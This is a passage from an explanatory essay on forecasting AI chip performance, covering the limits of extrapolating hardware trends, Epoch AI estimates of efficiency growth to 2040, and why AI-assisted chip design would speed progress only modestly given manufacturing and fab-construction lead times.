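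Nesov doubts that a forecaster should set aside particular gains as one-off, because much of Moore's Law probably consists of one-off gains that different people notice at different times. This is a good reason to be wary of listing the sources of hardware gains. A forecaster who does so can see the known ones running out but can't count inventions that nobody has made yet. A list made in 2016 would have left out tensor cores.

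But by 2017 the price of computing was falling much more slowly than before, which is why Carey's range was so wide. OpenAI's compute trend is another reason for caution about extrapolating. It fitted the data well for six years, but the growth depended on budgets that started very small, as anyone who looked into its source could see.

The longer the forecast, the stronger the case for modelling how hardware improvements run out. If energy efficiency and computing per dollar keep improving at the same rate as each other, as Epoch AI has found, growth of 40% a year from 2025 to 2040 would improve both 156-fold. That is slightly more than the 144-fold improvement in FP16 efficiency that the model by Ho and colleagues allows beyond Nvidia's B300. Growth of 30% a year would give a 51-fold gain, which is within the limit. For forecasts to 2030, the measured trend at a fixed number format is the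 better guide. For 2040, a forecaster who simply extends 40% growth assumes that chips will reach their estimated physical limit without slowing down first.

### Could AI speed up chip design?

AI might itself speed up hardware improvement. Google's engineers reported in 2021 that a machine learning system could arrange the blocks of a chip in hours, and the company has used the method for its TPUs. But other researchers dispute that it beats conventional software, and arranging blocks is only one step in designing a chip, so the result is weak evidence that AI can make whole generations of chips better.

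Dean expected leading AI companies to automate the design of specialised chips in 2027, and took OpenAI's hiring of Google's TPU designers as an early sign of such plans. Yet this raised his estimate of the average 2027 AI chip's computing per square millimetre only from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. The extra 9% equals about three and a half months of ordinary progress at the rate he used. Most of it would come from chips specialised for running models rather than training them. Dean predicted a small effect because hardware gains are getting harder and because he expected companies to direct most of their automated research elsewhere.

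Even very fast design would leave the time needed for manufacturing. If design takes d months, AI makes it s times as fast, and manufacturing and deployment take f months, a new chip arrives after

d/s + f months.

If a new chip takes 30 months from start to finish, about as long as a Google TPU, and design takes half of that, making design ten times as fast would shorten the total to 16.5 months. Faster design alone could not bring it below 15 months. Replacing the old chips then takes more time. When the world's computing stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips bought in the last year make up 60% of it, so a chip twice as fast would raise total capacity by at most 60% above what it would otherwise be in its first year on sale.

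Better designs also don't produce more wafers. Epoch AI estimates that a significant upgrade of a chip factory takes about two years and the largest datacentres take two to five. One commenter on Nesov's essay expects factory capacity to hold back AI around 2028 even if investors keep paying, unless AI can greatly speed up AI research or factory construction.
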